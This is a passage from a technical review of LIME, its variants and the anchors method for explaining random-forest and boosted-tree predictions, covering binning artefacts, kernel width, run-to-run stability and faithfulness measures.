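| 27,100 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 29,900 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 30,100 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 42,000 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The applicants earning 29,900 and 30,100 get opposite decisions but identical explanations. The rejected applicant's chart shows income as a strong point, although income is the sole reason for the rejection. The applicants earning 26,900 and 27,100 get the same decision, but the weight jumps from −0.62 to 0.54 because a quartile lies between their incomes. The kernel width makes no difference here because only one feature matters. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that such jumps could account for the instability other researchers have observed when explaining similar inputs.

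More generally, two forests with the same average output in every grid cell get the same LIME explanations for every input, even if they arrange their boxes differently inside the cells. The explanations hide more of these differences when the bins fit the model poorly. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares quartile grids with cells learned by a decision tree. On a housing data set, the tree needed 80 leaves to produce more uniform cells than a quartile grid with 441 occupied cells. On a diabetes data set, it needed 224 leaves to do better than a grid with 428 occupied cells. The comparison used the true target values instead of a model's predictions, so it is only indirect evidence about forests.

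Turning the binning off removes the grid, but LIME still fits a straight line to a step function, which smooths over the steps. An experiment by Patel gives an idea of how much. He replaced people's ages with the midpoints of a few bins before passing them to his 200-tree census forest, which made the steps in its response to age coarser. He then explained the same 120 people with LIME's own binning off. With three bins of equal width, LIME's weight for age typically changed by about three times as much as it did between two runs on the original forest. With ten bins, it changed by at most a tenth of that run-to-run difference, too little for a user comparing single runs to notice. Patel names smoothing by the linear fit as one possible reason the change was so small.

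In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what a user can learn from an explanation when the model may be arbitrarily complicated. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. They prove that neither anchors nor SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory, is informative for the class of all decision trees. Both become informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow.

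Their theorems on trees do not cover LIME with bins, but a similar argument applies. A deep enough regression tree can put each applicant in any finite set into its own tiny box, give each box any output, and slightly adjust its output in the rest of each grid cell to keep the cell's average the same. LIME's weights would not change. Knowing that each tree in an ensemble is shallow only partly helps, because many shallow trees can together behave like one very deep tree.

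### Changing the number of bins

Whether a relevant feature appears in LIME's explanation can depend on the number of bins. In one experiment, Garreau and von Luxburg used LIME to explain a linear model's prediction for an input near the centre. The model used ten features, each spread evenly between −10 and 10. The features got clear weights with four bins, but all ten weights were close to zero with five.

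The same thing happens to a tree with a single cut at 0 that outputs 0 below the cut and 1 above it. With four bins, an input of 1 falls in the bin from 0 to 5. The model's average output is 1 if the feature stays in that bin and 1/3 if it leaves, so the weight is 0.67. With five bins, the same input falls in the bin from −2 to 2, where the average is 1/2. Two of the other four bins are below the cut and two are above it, so their average is also 1/2, and the model's only feature gets a weight of 0.

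LIME's documentation lists quartiles, deciles and entropy-based bins as built-in options, so a user would need custom code to get five equal bins. But quartiles can also leave a feature that the model uses with no weight. If the income tree's threshold were about 35,600 instead of 30,000, a third of the draws from the bin between 27,000 and 41,000 would pass the test. A third of the draws from the other three bins would also pass, because one of those bins lies entirely above the threshold and two lie below it. LIME would then give income no weight for anyone earning between 27,000 and 41,000, even though the model uses only income.

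*Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* adds that if the altered inputs stay the same, only the edges of the input's own bin affect the weights, because the surrogate receives a 0 for every other bin. It concludes that splitting a feature into more than three bins brings no benefit. In LIME's software, however, the number of bins also determines where the altered inputs fall, so adding bins far from the input can still change the weights. The same analysis shows how someone could manipulate an explanation without changing the model, by changing how many altered inputs fall into each bin.

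LIME's weights also rank the features, but such a ranking is hard to judge from outside the model. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) reports how far predictions shifted when LIME's highest-ranked features were removed. For a random forest, the fidelity score fell from 0.875 with three features removed to 0.757 with 82 removed, but for XGBoost, which uses boosted trees, it fell only from 0.622 to 0.620. LIME might have ranked the three decisive features first for XGBoost, or the model's predictions might shift by about that much whichever features are removed. SHAP's rankings scored 0.620 throughout, so the nearly constant score probably has little to do with LIME's bins. With access to the trees, one could compare LIME's ranking with the features tested on the paths to the relevant leaves.

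### Changing the kernel width

Even a tree with four leaves can produce a LIME weight that changes sign as the kernel width varies. Suppose the tree outputs 1 if both of its features are in their top quarter or if neither is, and 0 otherwise. For an input with both features in their top quarter, the output is 1, and moving only one feature out of its top quarter changes it to 0. Locally, then, both values support the prediction.

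When feature 1 stays in the top quarter, the tree outputs 1 only if feature 2 stays there too, so the average output over these altered inputs is q. When feature 1 leaves, the tree outputs 1 only if feature 2 also leaves, so the average is 1 − q. The weight of feature 1 is therefore 2q − 1, and feature 2 has the same weight by symmetry. At the default width this is −0.32, so LIME's chart shows both values as evidence against a prediction that depends on them. The weights are positive only at widths below about 0.67. A user who checked the fit would see that it is poor, since R² is 0.18 and the surrogate predicts 0.13 for an input where the tree outputs 1.

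At the width where the sign changes, both weights are 0. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), their first analysis of LIME, Garreau and von Luxburg found that certain widths can give a relevant feature of a linear model a weight of 0. That analysis measured distance between the actual values instead of counting changed bins. They later showed that in the default version, the weights for a linear model do not depend on the kernel width. The weights for a tree can depend on it because the effect of one feature can depend on another.

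Without a ridge penalty, as the width tends to 0, a feature's weight approaches the model's average output in the input's cell minus its average in the cells reached by changing only that feature's bin. For the four-leaf tree, this limit is 1 for both features. Garreau and von Luxburg's later paper incorrectly states that all feature weights tend to 0 as the width does. This contradicts the paper's own result for linear models, in which the width does not appear, and the formula for a box in the input's own cell, where q approaches 1 and the weight approaches I(A). Weights vanished in the experiments because of the software's ridge penalty.

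The feature weights can also be zero when binning is turned off. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) explained a random forest trained on wine data at several kernel widths. At a width of 0.1, all feature weights were zero, and nearly all the kernel weight was on the input itself. The ranking of the features changed between widths of 0.75 and 100. Even a correct local slope would not help here, because a forest's output is flat inside each box.

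Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths to avoid vanishing weights and consider the default width satisfactory. For trees, a wide kernel avoids the ridge problem, but it gives distant boxes more influence and can reverse the sign of a weight, as happens with the four-leaf tree. Gaudel and colleagues advise users who get uninformative weights for a forest to choose a larger width or replace the linear surrogate with rules.

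## How stable and faithful are LIME's explanations, and do later versions improve them?

The artefacts in the previous section would remain even if LIME drew unlimited samples. In practice it draws a few thousand, and a second run on the same prediction draws different ones, so the weights also contain random error. Researchers have proposed many modified versions of LIME to make its explanations more consistent, more faithful, or both.

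### Three kinds of instability

LIME's explanations can vary between repeated runs on one input, between similar inputs, and between settings.

The random error between repeated runs can be estimated from the surrogate's typical error, s, and the number of altered inputs LIME draws, n. The weight of a numerical feature with four bins varies between runs with a standard deviation of roughly s / √(n · 1/4 · 3/4), because the feature keeps its bin one time in four. For an error of 0.2 and 5,000 altered inputs, the standard deviation is 0.0065. A weight of 0.30 hardly changes, but two features whose true weights are 0.035 and 0.030 appear in the wrong order in about three runs out of ten.

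Many studies use the Jaccard index to compare the lists of top features from two runs. It is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of five that share four features score 4/6, or 0.67, and two that share three score 0.43. The index ignores the features' order and weights. Other studies use the cosine similarity of the weights, which is 1 when one set of weights is a positive multiple of the other and depends mostly on the largest weights. If one run gives four features the weights 0.50, 0.30, 0.02 and 0.01, and the next run swaps the last two, the cosine similarity is above 0.999 but the Jaccard index of the top three features is only 0.5. The same method can therefore look very stable in one study and unstable in another.

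Two papers measure whether similar inputs get similar explanations. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) averages the cosine similarity between an input's explanation and those of its nearest neighbours in the data. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) adds a little noise to an input and compares the top five features before and after. Faithful explanations can still score low, because a model may rely on different features for similar inputs. In the example forest, collateral decides the outcome for applicant 101 but makes no difference for applicant 111, so a faithful explanation has to change between them.

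No standard score measures how much LIME's explanations change between settings. Researchers usually vary the kernel width or the sampling range and check whether the feature weights keep their signs and order.

None of these measures shows whether an explanation is right. A program that ignored the model and always printed the same weights would be perfectly stable. Faithfulness needs a separate measure, usually R² or the root mean squared error (RMSE). When Bouyahia and Kalogeratos explained a neural network trained on wine data, LIME's weights had a cosine similarity of 0.999 between runs, but the average R² was only 0.32, meaning that the explanations left about two thirds of the variation unexplained.

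### Early evidence

The 2016 LIME paper tested faithfulness on models whose workings were known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs, limiting each model to at most ten words for any review. They then used LIME, with 15,000 altered inputs, to pick ten words per review. On average, LIME found more than 90 percent of the words the model had used, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A simpler method, which removed one word at a time, did much worse on the decision trees because this often left a tree's output unchanged.

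This was good evidence that LIME can find the relevant features of a simple text model. It did not test whether the weights had the right size or sign, and LIME was not penalized for listing extra words when a model had used fewer than ten. The result also provides little evidence about forests, because a forest with hundreds of trees may use almost every column of a table for each prediction, leaving no short list of features to recover.

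In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME's explanations can be stable for linear models but are not always stable for nonlinear ones, according to *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019). Zhang and colleagues then tested LIME on tree ensembles. They generated data with eight features, used a small decision tree on the first three to divide the data into six regions, and made the label depend on different features in different regions. (The printed labelling rule would give every point the same label, so they apparently used a slightly different one.) They trained a random forest and a set of boosted trees on the data, and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region.

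The top three features varied between runs. LIME also tended to choose the features that separate the regions and to miss those that matter within a region. When Zhang and colleagues cut the sampling range to a tenth for one point, LIME found the three local features. The forest had therefore used those features there, and LIME had missed them because of the wider range, not because the forest had failed to learn the local pattern. The narrower range also helped for the boosted trees, although one of the region-separating features stayed prominent.

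Zhang and colleagues trained another forest to imitate COMPAS, a program that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. In 50 runs on each of two people, LIME consistently selected the same five features, including race and age. Zhang and colleagues considered these explanations trustworthy because they varied so little, but consistency does not rule out errors caused by LIME's bins or kernel, which recur in every run.

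Two further studies measured how much LIME varies on forests. Zafar and Khan (2019), in *DLIME*, ran LIME ten times on one patient from each of three medical data sets. The average Jaccard distance between runs (one minus the index) was 9, 18 and 16 percent for random forests, and 58, 55 and 39 percent for neural networks. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, trained a 500-tree forest to tell malignant from benign breast tumours using 30 features. They explained the prediction for one patient 20 times, with 1,000 altered inputs per run. The same two features led the list in every run, so the index for the top two was 1.0. For the top feature alone it was 0.61, which corresponds to one of the two coming first in 15 runs and the other in 5. For the top five features it was 0.59.

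That patient's result was worse than average. Across 50 patients, the index for the top five features averaged 0.80. So on forests, LIME usually finds the same leading features from run to run, but the order and the lower-ranked features are less reliable.

### Better samples and more samples

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) changes how LIME uses its kernel. On images, the kernel gives nearly all of LIME's altered inputs almost no weight. At the default width for images, an altered image that lacks one of 20 patches has a weight of about one ten-millionth, and only about one altered image in 50,000 lacks at most one patch. As with very narrow kernels on tables, the ridge penalty then pulls the explanation's weights towards zero. GLIME instead uses the kernel to draw close inputs more often, and counts each equally. This gives the same explanation weights as LIME in the long run but needs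 far fewer samples. On 100 photographs, LIME's top 20 patches had a Jaccard index of about 0.4 between runs even with more than 2,000 samples, while GLIME was stable with 200 to 400.

Building the kernel into the sampling, as GLIME does, should help much less with tables, because LIME's default kernel for them is already very wide. With ten numerical features, this change would keep a feature in its original bin 27 percent of the time instead of 25 percent. Khadka and colleagues compared LIME and GLIME on 18 neural networks trained on tables, and both had an average R² of 0.502. GLIME's explanations were slightly more stable when the input changed a little, with a stability index of 0.90 against LIME's 0.88. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos found a larger improvement in fit, so the evidence for tables is mixed.

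Tan and colleagues also propose versions of LIME that add random noise directly to the input, which keeps the samples close to that input. With a tree ensemble, however, these samples can all fall in one region where the prediction is constant, and every weight in the explanation is then zero.

S-LIME keeps LIME's sampling and adjusts the number of samples. (Gaudel and colleagues' method of the same name, in the previous section, is a different one.) The lasso adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one most correlated with the error that remains. Before accepting a choice, S-LIME compares the two best candidates and tests whether the winner would probably win again with fresh samples. If the test is inconclusive, it computes how many samples it needs and starts again:

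n′ = n · (Z_α / Z_p)²

Here Z_α is the test score required for the chosen confidence level, and Z_p is the score observed. If the required score is 1.645 and 1,000 samples give a score of 0.5, S-LIME needs about 10,800 samples. If two features matter equally, no number of samples is enough, so the user has to set a maximum.

On the 50 breast tumour patients, S-LIME raised the average Jaccard index from 0.81 to 0.96 for the top four features, but only from 0.80 to 0.84 for the top five. S-LIME could draw up to 10,000 samples, while LIME had 1,000, a fifth of its current default. Zhou, Hooker and Wang did not compare S-LIME with ordinary LIME at 10,000 samples, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from its test rather than the extra samples.

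### Removing the randomness or adding prior knowledge

DLIME, by Zafar and Khan, avoids random sampling. It groups the training data into clusters of similar records. To explain a prediction, it finds the training record nearest to the input and fits a linear formula to the records in that record's cluster. The same input always gets the same explanation, so the Jaccard distance between runs is zero by construction.

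The drawback is that the neighbourhood has few data points and is sometimes very broad. Each of the paper's three data sets split into only two clusters, so at least one neighbourhood contained half of the training data or more. The hepatitis data had 80 usable patients, 64 of them for training, so the smaller cluster had at most 32 patients from which to fit a formula for about 20 features. Zafar and Khan did not measure faithfulness, though they acknowledge that small data sets may make the explanations less accurate.

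BayLIME treats each weight as uncertain and combines a guess based on prior knowledge with the estimate from the samples, in proportion to the confidence in each. If the two count equally, the weight varies half as much between runs but also takes on half of any error in the guess. *BayLIME* (2020) reports better consistency between runs, less sensitivity to the kernel and higher fidelity. These benefits depend on where the prior comes from, and a strong prior makes runs agree even if it is wrong about the model.

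Bouyahia and Kalogeratos tested these methods on eight data sets. The table shows the averages of their results.

| Method | Similarity between runs | Similarity between neighbours | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| GLIME | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| DLIME | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| BayLIME, without prior knowledge | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| LIME with a decision tree | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
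| LIME with a neural decision tree | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

DLIME removes LIME's randomness, so its explanations are perfectly stable between runs, but it has the lowest R² in the table. Its explanations also differ more between neighbouring inputs than LIME's do on all eight data sets.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The explained model was always a neural network, not a tree ensemble, and BayLIME's R² is suspiciously high. In this test, BayLIME fitted a linear formula, as LIME does, using the same samples and weighting and no informative prior, so its R² should have been about the same as LIME's. Differences in the set-up may explain part of the gap.

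### Replacing the linear formula

A linear surrogate is still limited even with better sampling, so several recent methods use a more flexible surrogate or fit the surrogate to a different part of the input space.

The last row of the table shows Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's own proposal, a neural decision tree, which has gradual transitions in place of sharp thresholds. They first fit an ordinary tree to the altered inputs and the model's outputs, then soften its thresholds and tune it by gradient descent. It had the highest R² of the methods tested on six of the eight data sets. On California house prices, its R² was 0.96, against 0.30 for LIME's linear formula. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, the linear formula did better, with 0.87 against 0.71.

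The neural tree was less stable between runs, with a cosine similarity of only 0.82 on images of handwritten digits. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that the variation may raise the chance of finding the most faithful explanation, though this is little help to a user who runs the method once. A tree-shaped surrogate seems a natural match for tree ensembles, but the researchers used a random forest only to illustrate the shape of the surrogate's boundaries, so the surrogate's fit to such models remains unmeasured.

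HF-LIME, by Shrestha and colleagues, was tested on random forests. It draws samples from a ball around the input and fits a formula made of hinge functions, which are flat on one side of a chosen value and sloped on the other. The formula can also include products of these functions to represent interactions between features. Shrestha and colleagues compared HF-LIME with LIME and with LEMON, a 2023 method that uses the same ball but fits a linear formula. The table gives the average RMSE on 200-tree random forests at LIME's default kernel width.

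| Data set | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.376 | 0.124 | 0.065 |
| Diabetes | 0.247 | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| Breast cancer | 0.367 | 0.065 | 0.040 |
| Credit | 0.320 | 0.145 | 0.090 |
| Liver disease | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.068 |

Over the five data sets, the average error is 0.30 for LIME, 0.11 for LEMON and 0.07 for HF-LIME. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the sampling rather than the more flexible formula. LIME does better at a kernel width of 1, where the averages are 0.16, 0.10 and 0.06.

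This comparison favours LEMON and HF-LIME, because Shrestha and colleagues measured every error on 50,000 artificial inputs from the same kind of ball that those two methods use for fitting, while LIME fits its formula to samples from a much wider area. A low RMSE can also mean little in a small neighbourhood, because a constant would fit well wherever the forest's output barely changes. Shrestha and colleagues describe HF-LIME as more stable too, but they measured how much the RMSE varies from one input to another and did not test whether repeated runs give the same explanation.

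ABLE concentrates on the boundary where the model's decision changes. It adds noise to the input to create 150 nearby points, moves each one just far enough to change the predicted class, and then moves it back just far enough to restore the original class. ABLE fits a logistic regression to the resulting pairs of points, which lie close to the boundary on either side. Khadka and colleagues tested it on six data sets with three kinds of neural network each, using 100 inputs per data set. Depending on how ABLE searched for the boundary, its average R² was between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with 0.50 for LIME. The Jaccard index after a small change to the input was between 0.90 and 0.93, compared with 0.88 for LIME.

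Three of ABLE's four versions need the model's gradient, which is zero almost everywhere in a tree ensemble. The fourth needs only the model's outputs, so it could work on a forest. It had the lowest scores of the four (an R² of 0.83 and an index of 0.90) and took two to four seconds per explanation, while LIME took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Khadka and colleagues did not test any tree ensembles. They also scored each method on its own kind of neighbourhood, and ABLE's was very small. A neural network with a smooth output is close to linear at that scale, but a forest's output still changes in steps.

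### Samples that describe nobody

The evaluations of HF-LIME, ABLE and the neural decision tree all measured faithfulness on artificial inputs. None tested whether the surrogate also matches the model on real records near the input, so it is unknown whether the gains would hold for those records.

The difference matters because a forest's output is largely arbitrary where it has no training data. Suppose that everyone in a bank's data who has repaid a loan also has a steady income. One tree tests the loan first and classifies everyone who has repaid one as a good customer. Another tests income first and classifies everyone without a steady income as a bad customer. The two trees can agree on every past applicant and still disagree about someone with a repaid loan and no steady income. The forest's score for that person depends on how many trees happened to test the loan first. LIME draws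 features independently, so it generates such combinations and includes their scores in its fit.

The three-tree example forest shows how much this can change an explanation. For applicant 111, without a kernel, LIME gives income a weight of 0.50, the repaid loan 0.33 and collateral 0.17. If we leave out the two kinds of applicant who have a repaid loan but no income, and weight the other six equally, the least-squares weights become 0.33 for income, 0.50 for the repaid loan and 0.22 for collateral, so the loan now ranks first. On those six kinds of applicant, the new formula has an RMSE of 0.08, compared with 0.12 for the original. Both formulas correctly summarize the same forest, but the original partly describes its predictions for kinds of applicant the bank will never have.

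Random error does not cause this problem, so repeating the run would not reveal it. Zhou, Hooker and Wang cite Hooker and Mentch's earlier warning that permutation importance, a common method that shuffles one column of a table at a time, can be highly misleading for the same reason. Someone can even design a model so that explanations based on artificial samples do not reveal a feature it uses.

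Some versions of LIME use real data to avoid such samples. DLIME fits its formula only to real records. *MeLIME* (2020) describes two similar methods, K-LIME, which divides the data into clusters and fits one formula to each, and LIME-SUP, which divides the data with a tree. These methods need enough real records near the input, which small data sets often lack. CALIME instead generates artificial records that follow cause-and-effect relations estimated from the data. In Khadka and colleagues' tests, its average R² was 0.61, against 0.50 for LIME, though again on its own samples. Each explanation took about a minute, and after a small change to the input, CALIME's Jaccard index was only 0.44, half of LIME's.

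### What a user can check

The simplest test of stability is to run LIME again, which takes only seconds for a forest's prediction. If a feature's rank or sign changes between runs, the user should draw more samples or avoid relying on it. Quadrupling the number of samples halves the random error. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable, but it hides the variation without reducing it.

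Ribeiro and colleagues also suggested estimating the faithfulness of each explanation and showing it to the user. LIME's software already returns R² and the surrogate's prediction for the input, but a better test uses real records from outside the training data. The user can take the 50 or so records most similar to the input, run both the forest and the surrogate on them, and report the typical difference between the two predictions. If the surrogate fits the altered inputs well but these records badly, its weights mostly describe how the forest behaves on artificial cases.

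Changing the kernel width can change which feature ranks first, as it did for applicant 100 in the example forest. Repeated runs at a single width would not reveal this, so the width also needs varying, for instance to half and twice the default. An explanation that passes all these tests can still be wrong about the forest. For tree ensembles, an exact check can determine whether it is.

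## How does the anchors method find its rules?

A loan officer can't tell from any of the improved versions of LIME which other applicants an explanation covers. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) make this their main criticism of linear explanations, including their own. They argue that people hardly understand a model if they are often confident but wrong about what it will do.

An anchor is an if-then rule, so anyone can check whether it applies to a new case. For the earlier sentence "This is not bad", the anchor is that if "not" and "bad" both appear, the network almost always predicts "positive".

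### Precision and coverage

A rule r is a list of conditions that the input x satisfies. Let D be the perturbation distribution, and D(z | r) the same distribution restricted to inputs that satisfy r. The model's output f(x) is now a class, not a score. Two numbers describe the rule:

precision(r) = probability that f(z) = f(x), for z drawn from D(z | r)

coverage(r) = probability that z satisfies r, for z drawn from D

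The rule is an anchor if its precision is at least a chosen threshold τ, usually 0.95. The method can only estimate precision from samples, so it accepts a rule when

P(precision(r) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the allowed probability of error. Among the rules that pass, it looks for the one with the highest coverage. Without this preference, it could simply list every feature value of the input, which would be precise but useless for any other case.

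The three-tree example forest approves an applicant who has a steady income and either a repaid loan or collateral. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, these are the possible rules for applicant 111, who has all three:

| Rule | Applicants covered | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conditions | all eight | 3/8 | 1 |
| Income | 111, 110, 101, 100 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Repaid loan | 111, 110, 011, 010 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
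| Collateral | 111, 101, 011, 001 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Income and repaid loan | 111, 110 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Income and collateral | 111, 101 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Repaid loan and collateral | 111, 011 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| All three | 111 | 1 | 1/8 |

Two rules tie for the highest coverage among those that pass, and the method returns only one. If it returns "income and repaid loan", the officer can see that the rule does not cover applicant 101. But the rule does not show that collateral could replace the repaid loan. An anchor gives conditions that are enough for the prediction, and other conditions may be enough too.

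For applicant 100, whom the forest rejects, the best anchor is "no repaid loan and no collateral". It leaves out the applicant's steady income, which LIME lists first at its default width. For applicant 000, "no steady income" is enough by itself and covers half of all applicants.

### Where the altered rows come from

LIME draws every feature independently. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues instead fix the rule's conditions and take the rest of the row as a whole from real data. Alibi, an open-source library from the company Seldon, builds on their code. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular* shows the steps:

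1. Draw random rows from the training data.
2. Draw the same number of training rows that satisfy the rule.
3. Copy the rule's columns, and only those, from the second set of rows into the first.
4. Run the model on the combined rows and count how often it predicts the same class as for the original input.

If too few training rows satisfy the whole rule, the code copies values from rows that satisfy part of it and fills in the remaining conditions one column at a time.

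This sampling keeps the correlations among the columns outside the rule, which LIME loses, but it breaks the correlations between those columns and the ones in the rule. Suppose, as in the previous section, that everyone who has repaid a loan also has a steady income, and that the six remaining kinds of applicant are equally common. Among real applicants, the rule "repaid loan" then has precision 1 and coverage 1/3. But the sampler also writes a repaid loan into the rows of people without an income, who make up a third of the data, and the forest predicts rejection for those rows. The measured precision is only 2/3, so the search has to add "income" to the rule, even though every real applicant with a repaid loan already has one.

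The formal definition, which restricts D to inputs that satisfy the rule, can therefore give a different precision from the sampler. Suppose only 3 percent of real applicants with a steady income lack both a repaid loan and collateral. By the definition, "income" has a precision of 0.97, so it is a valid anchor for applicant 111, and it has higher coverage than the longer rules. The sampler measures 0.97 only if 3 percent of applicants without an income also lack both. If half of all applicants have no income, and 40 percent of those lack both, the forest rejects 21.5 percent of the combined rows. The measured precision is then 0.785, which is too low for "income" to be a valid anchor.

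Where "income" does pass, the rule is right for 97 percent of the people it covers. The exceptions are all applicants like 100, who have neither a loan history nor collateral, and the rule is wrong for every such applicant.

### The search

With 30 yes/no features there are about a billion possible rules, far too many to test. The search starts from a rule with no conditions and adds one condition at a time. For a numerical feature, Seldon's code builds conditions from the edges of the bins. If the quartiles of income are 18,000, 27,000 and 41,000, an applicant earning 30,000 satisfies three conditions: income above 18,000, above 27,000, and at most 41,000. A rule can combine two of them into a range.

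In each round, the method has to find the most precise candidate rules without running the model more often than necessary. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. Each candidate rule is a machine, and playing it means drawing an altered row that satisfies the rule and running the model on that row. The reward is 1 if the predicted class matches the original prediction and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is the rule's precision.

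They use an existing algorithm called KL-LUCB, which keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound for each rule. If a share p of n samples matched, the bounds are the smallest and largest values of q for which

n · [ p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ] ≤ β

The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a true precision of q would fit the observed share p. A smaller δ makes β larger and the bounds wider. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

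1. Find the leader, the rule with the highest observed precision, and its closest rival, the other rule with the highest upper bound.
2. Draw one more sample for each of the two and update their bounds.
3. Stop when the rival's upper bound is no more than a tolerance ε above the leader's lower bound.

The method therefore draws few samples for clearly inferior candidates. For applicant 111, the candidates in the first round are "income", with a true precision of 0.75, and "repaid loan" and "collateral", with 0.5 each. If 100 samples per rule happen to match these precisions and β is 3, the lower bound for "income" is 0.64 and the upper bound for the other two is 0.62, so "income" is already clearly the best candidate.

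A search that keeps only the most precise rule in each round cannot undo a bad choice, so the full method uses beam search, which keeps the B most precise rules and extends all of them. It also samples the kept rules further, until each one's lower bound is above τ or its upper bound is below it. The search stores the valid rule with the highest coverage so far and drops any candidate that doesn't exceed this coverage, because adding conditions can only reduce coverage. When no candidates remain, it returns the stored rule. For applicant 111, the search finds the two valid pairs in the second round and doesn't need to test the rule with all three conditions.

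Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95, B to 10, ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05. The defaults in Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular_distributed module* are looser, with δ at 0.1, the tolerance at 0.15 and B at 1. (Confusingly, Alibi uses the name "tau" for the tolerance, not for the precision threshold.)

With B at 1, the search can return a much longer rule than necessary when a tree's features interact. Suppose a tree outputs 1 if two yes/no features are both present or both absent. Each is present in a quarter of the rows, independently of the other, and the table has eight more features that the tree never tests. For an input with all ten features present, the empty rule has a precision of 0.625. Adding one of the two relevant conditions lowers this to 0.25, while adding an irrelevant one leaves it at 0.625. The search therefore adds all eight irrelevant conditions first and ends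 with a rule of ten conditions, although the two relevant ones would be enough. With B at 10, it keeps all ten single conditions and finds the right pair in the next round.

### What the guarantee covers

With δ at 0.05, a rule that passes has a precision of at least 0.95 with a probability of at least 95 percent. This chance of error applies to each explanation separately, so up to 50 of every 1,000 rules could be expected to have a lower precision. The guarantee covers precision on the sampler's altered rows, which can differ from real ones as described above.

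Ribeiro and colleagues guarantee only that the rules kept in each round are probably within ε of the most precise candidates. They don't guarantee coverage, and beam search can miss a valid rule that covers more cases. A rule can also have exceptions, and proving that it has none requires an exact check of the trees, which is the subject of the next section. Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas (2021), in *Conclusive Local Interpretation Rules for Random Forests*, build rules without exceptions from the trees themselves, but these rules have more conditions and lower coverage.

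The number of samples needed to accept a rule depends on how far its precision is above the threshold. If every sample matches, 59 are enough for 95 percent confidence that the precision is at least 0.95, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. With β at 3, the formula above gives about 600 samples for an observed precision of 0.97 and about 2,700 for 0.96. The actual search needs more, because it tests many rules and checks each one repeatedly.

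### Anchors and LIME on boosted trees

To compare the two methods, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated people who see one explanation and then predict the model's output on new cases. They used census data on who earns more than 50,000 dollars (the adult data), records of whether released prisoners were arrested again, and loans from the website Lending Club. They trained a logistic regression, 400 boosted trees and a small neural network on each data set. They then explained the predictions for the validation rows and tested each explanation on separate test rows.

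The simulated anchor user makes a prediction only when the rule applies. It is less obvious how people would use LIME's weights, so there are two simulated LIME users. The naive one applies the linear formula to every test row. The tuned one makes a prediction only when the formula gives a high enough probability, with the cutoff chosen so that average precision equals that of anchors. These are the results for the boosted trees, in percent:

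| Data | Precision: anchors | Precision: naive LIME user | Coverage: anchors | Coverage: tuned LIME user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Recidivism | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Lending | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |

Anchors are far more precise than LIME explanations applied to every case, but a typical anchor covers few cases. On the recidivism data, it applies to fewer than one in 20 test rows. A user who naively applies LIME explanations to every row gets more than a quarter of the predictions wrong and can't tell which ones.

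Neither method wins on coverage at equal precision. Over all nine combinations of data and model, the tuned LIME user covers more rows in five and the anchor user in four. LIME does better on the adult data for every model, and anchors do better on the lending data for every model. However, no real person could be the tuned user. Ribeiro and colleagues chose the cutoffs by looking at the test results, and the best values ranged from 67 to 91 percent. A cutoff based on the distance from the explained row did worse. (A later section covers their study with 26 real users.)

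The precision on the recidivism data is 94.8 percent, slightly below the 95 percent threshold, and for the neural network it is 93.4 percent. The guarantee applies to altered rows and the test rows are real, so these results do not contradict it. The shortfall is small, but these figures are averages, so some individual rules may do much worse.

In one anchor for the lending model, a credit score of at most 649 was enough to predict a bad loan, while the anchor for an applicant with a middling score also needed a condition on the loan amount. Another anchor showed that the recidivism model predicted a new arrest for unmarried black men with one to five earlier offences whose crime was not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that this model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions.

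### Long, conflicting and missing anchors

Near a decision boundary, almost any change to the input can change the prediction, so the anchor needs many conditions. In one example, a model gives a married manual worker a probability of 0.57 of earning more than 50,000 dollars. The anchor fixes nine of his twelve features, including his country, race and age range, but shows little except that the case is borderline. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME's weights may be more useful for such a case, as long as the reader does not apply them to other people.

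When one class is very common, the anchor can instead be empty. If a model approves 96 percent of all altered applicants, the empty rule passes the threshold for any approved applicant. The Alibi library's documentation page *Anchors* warns that very imbalanced data can produce such anchors. They are correct, but they don't explain the individual decision.

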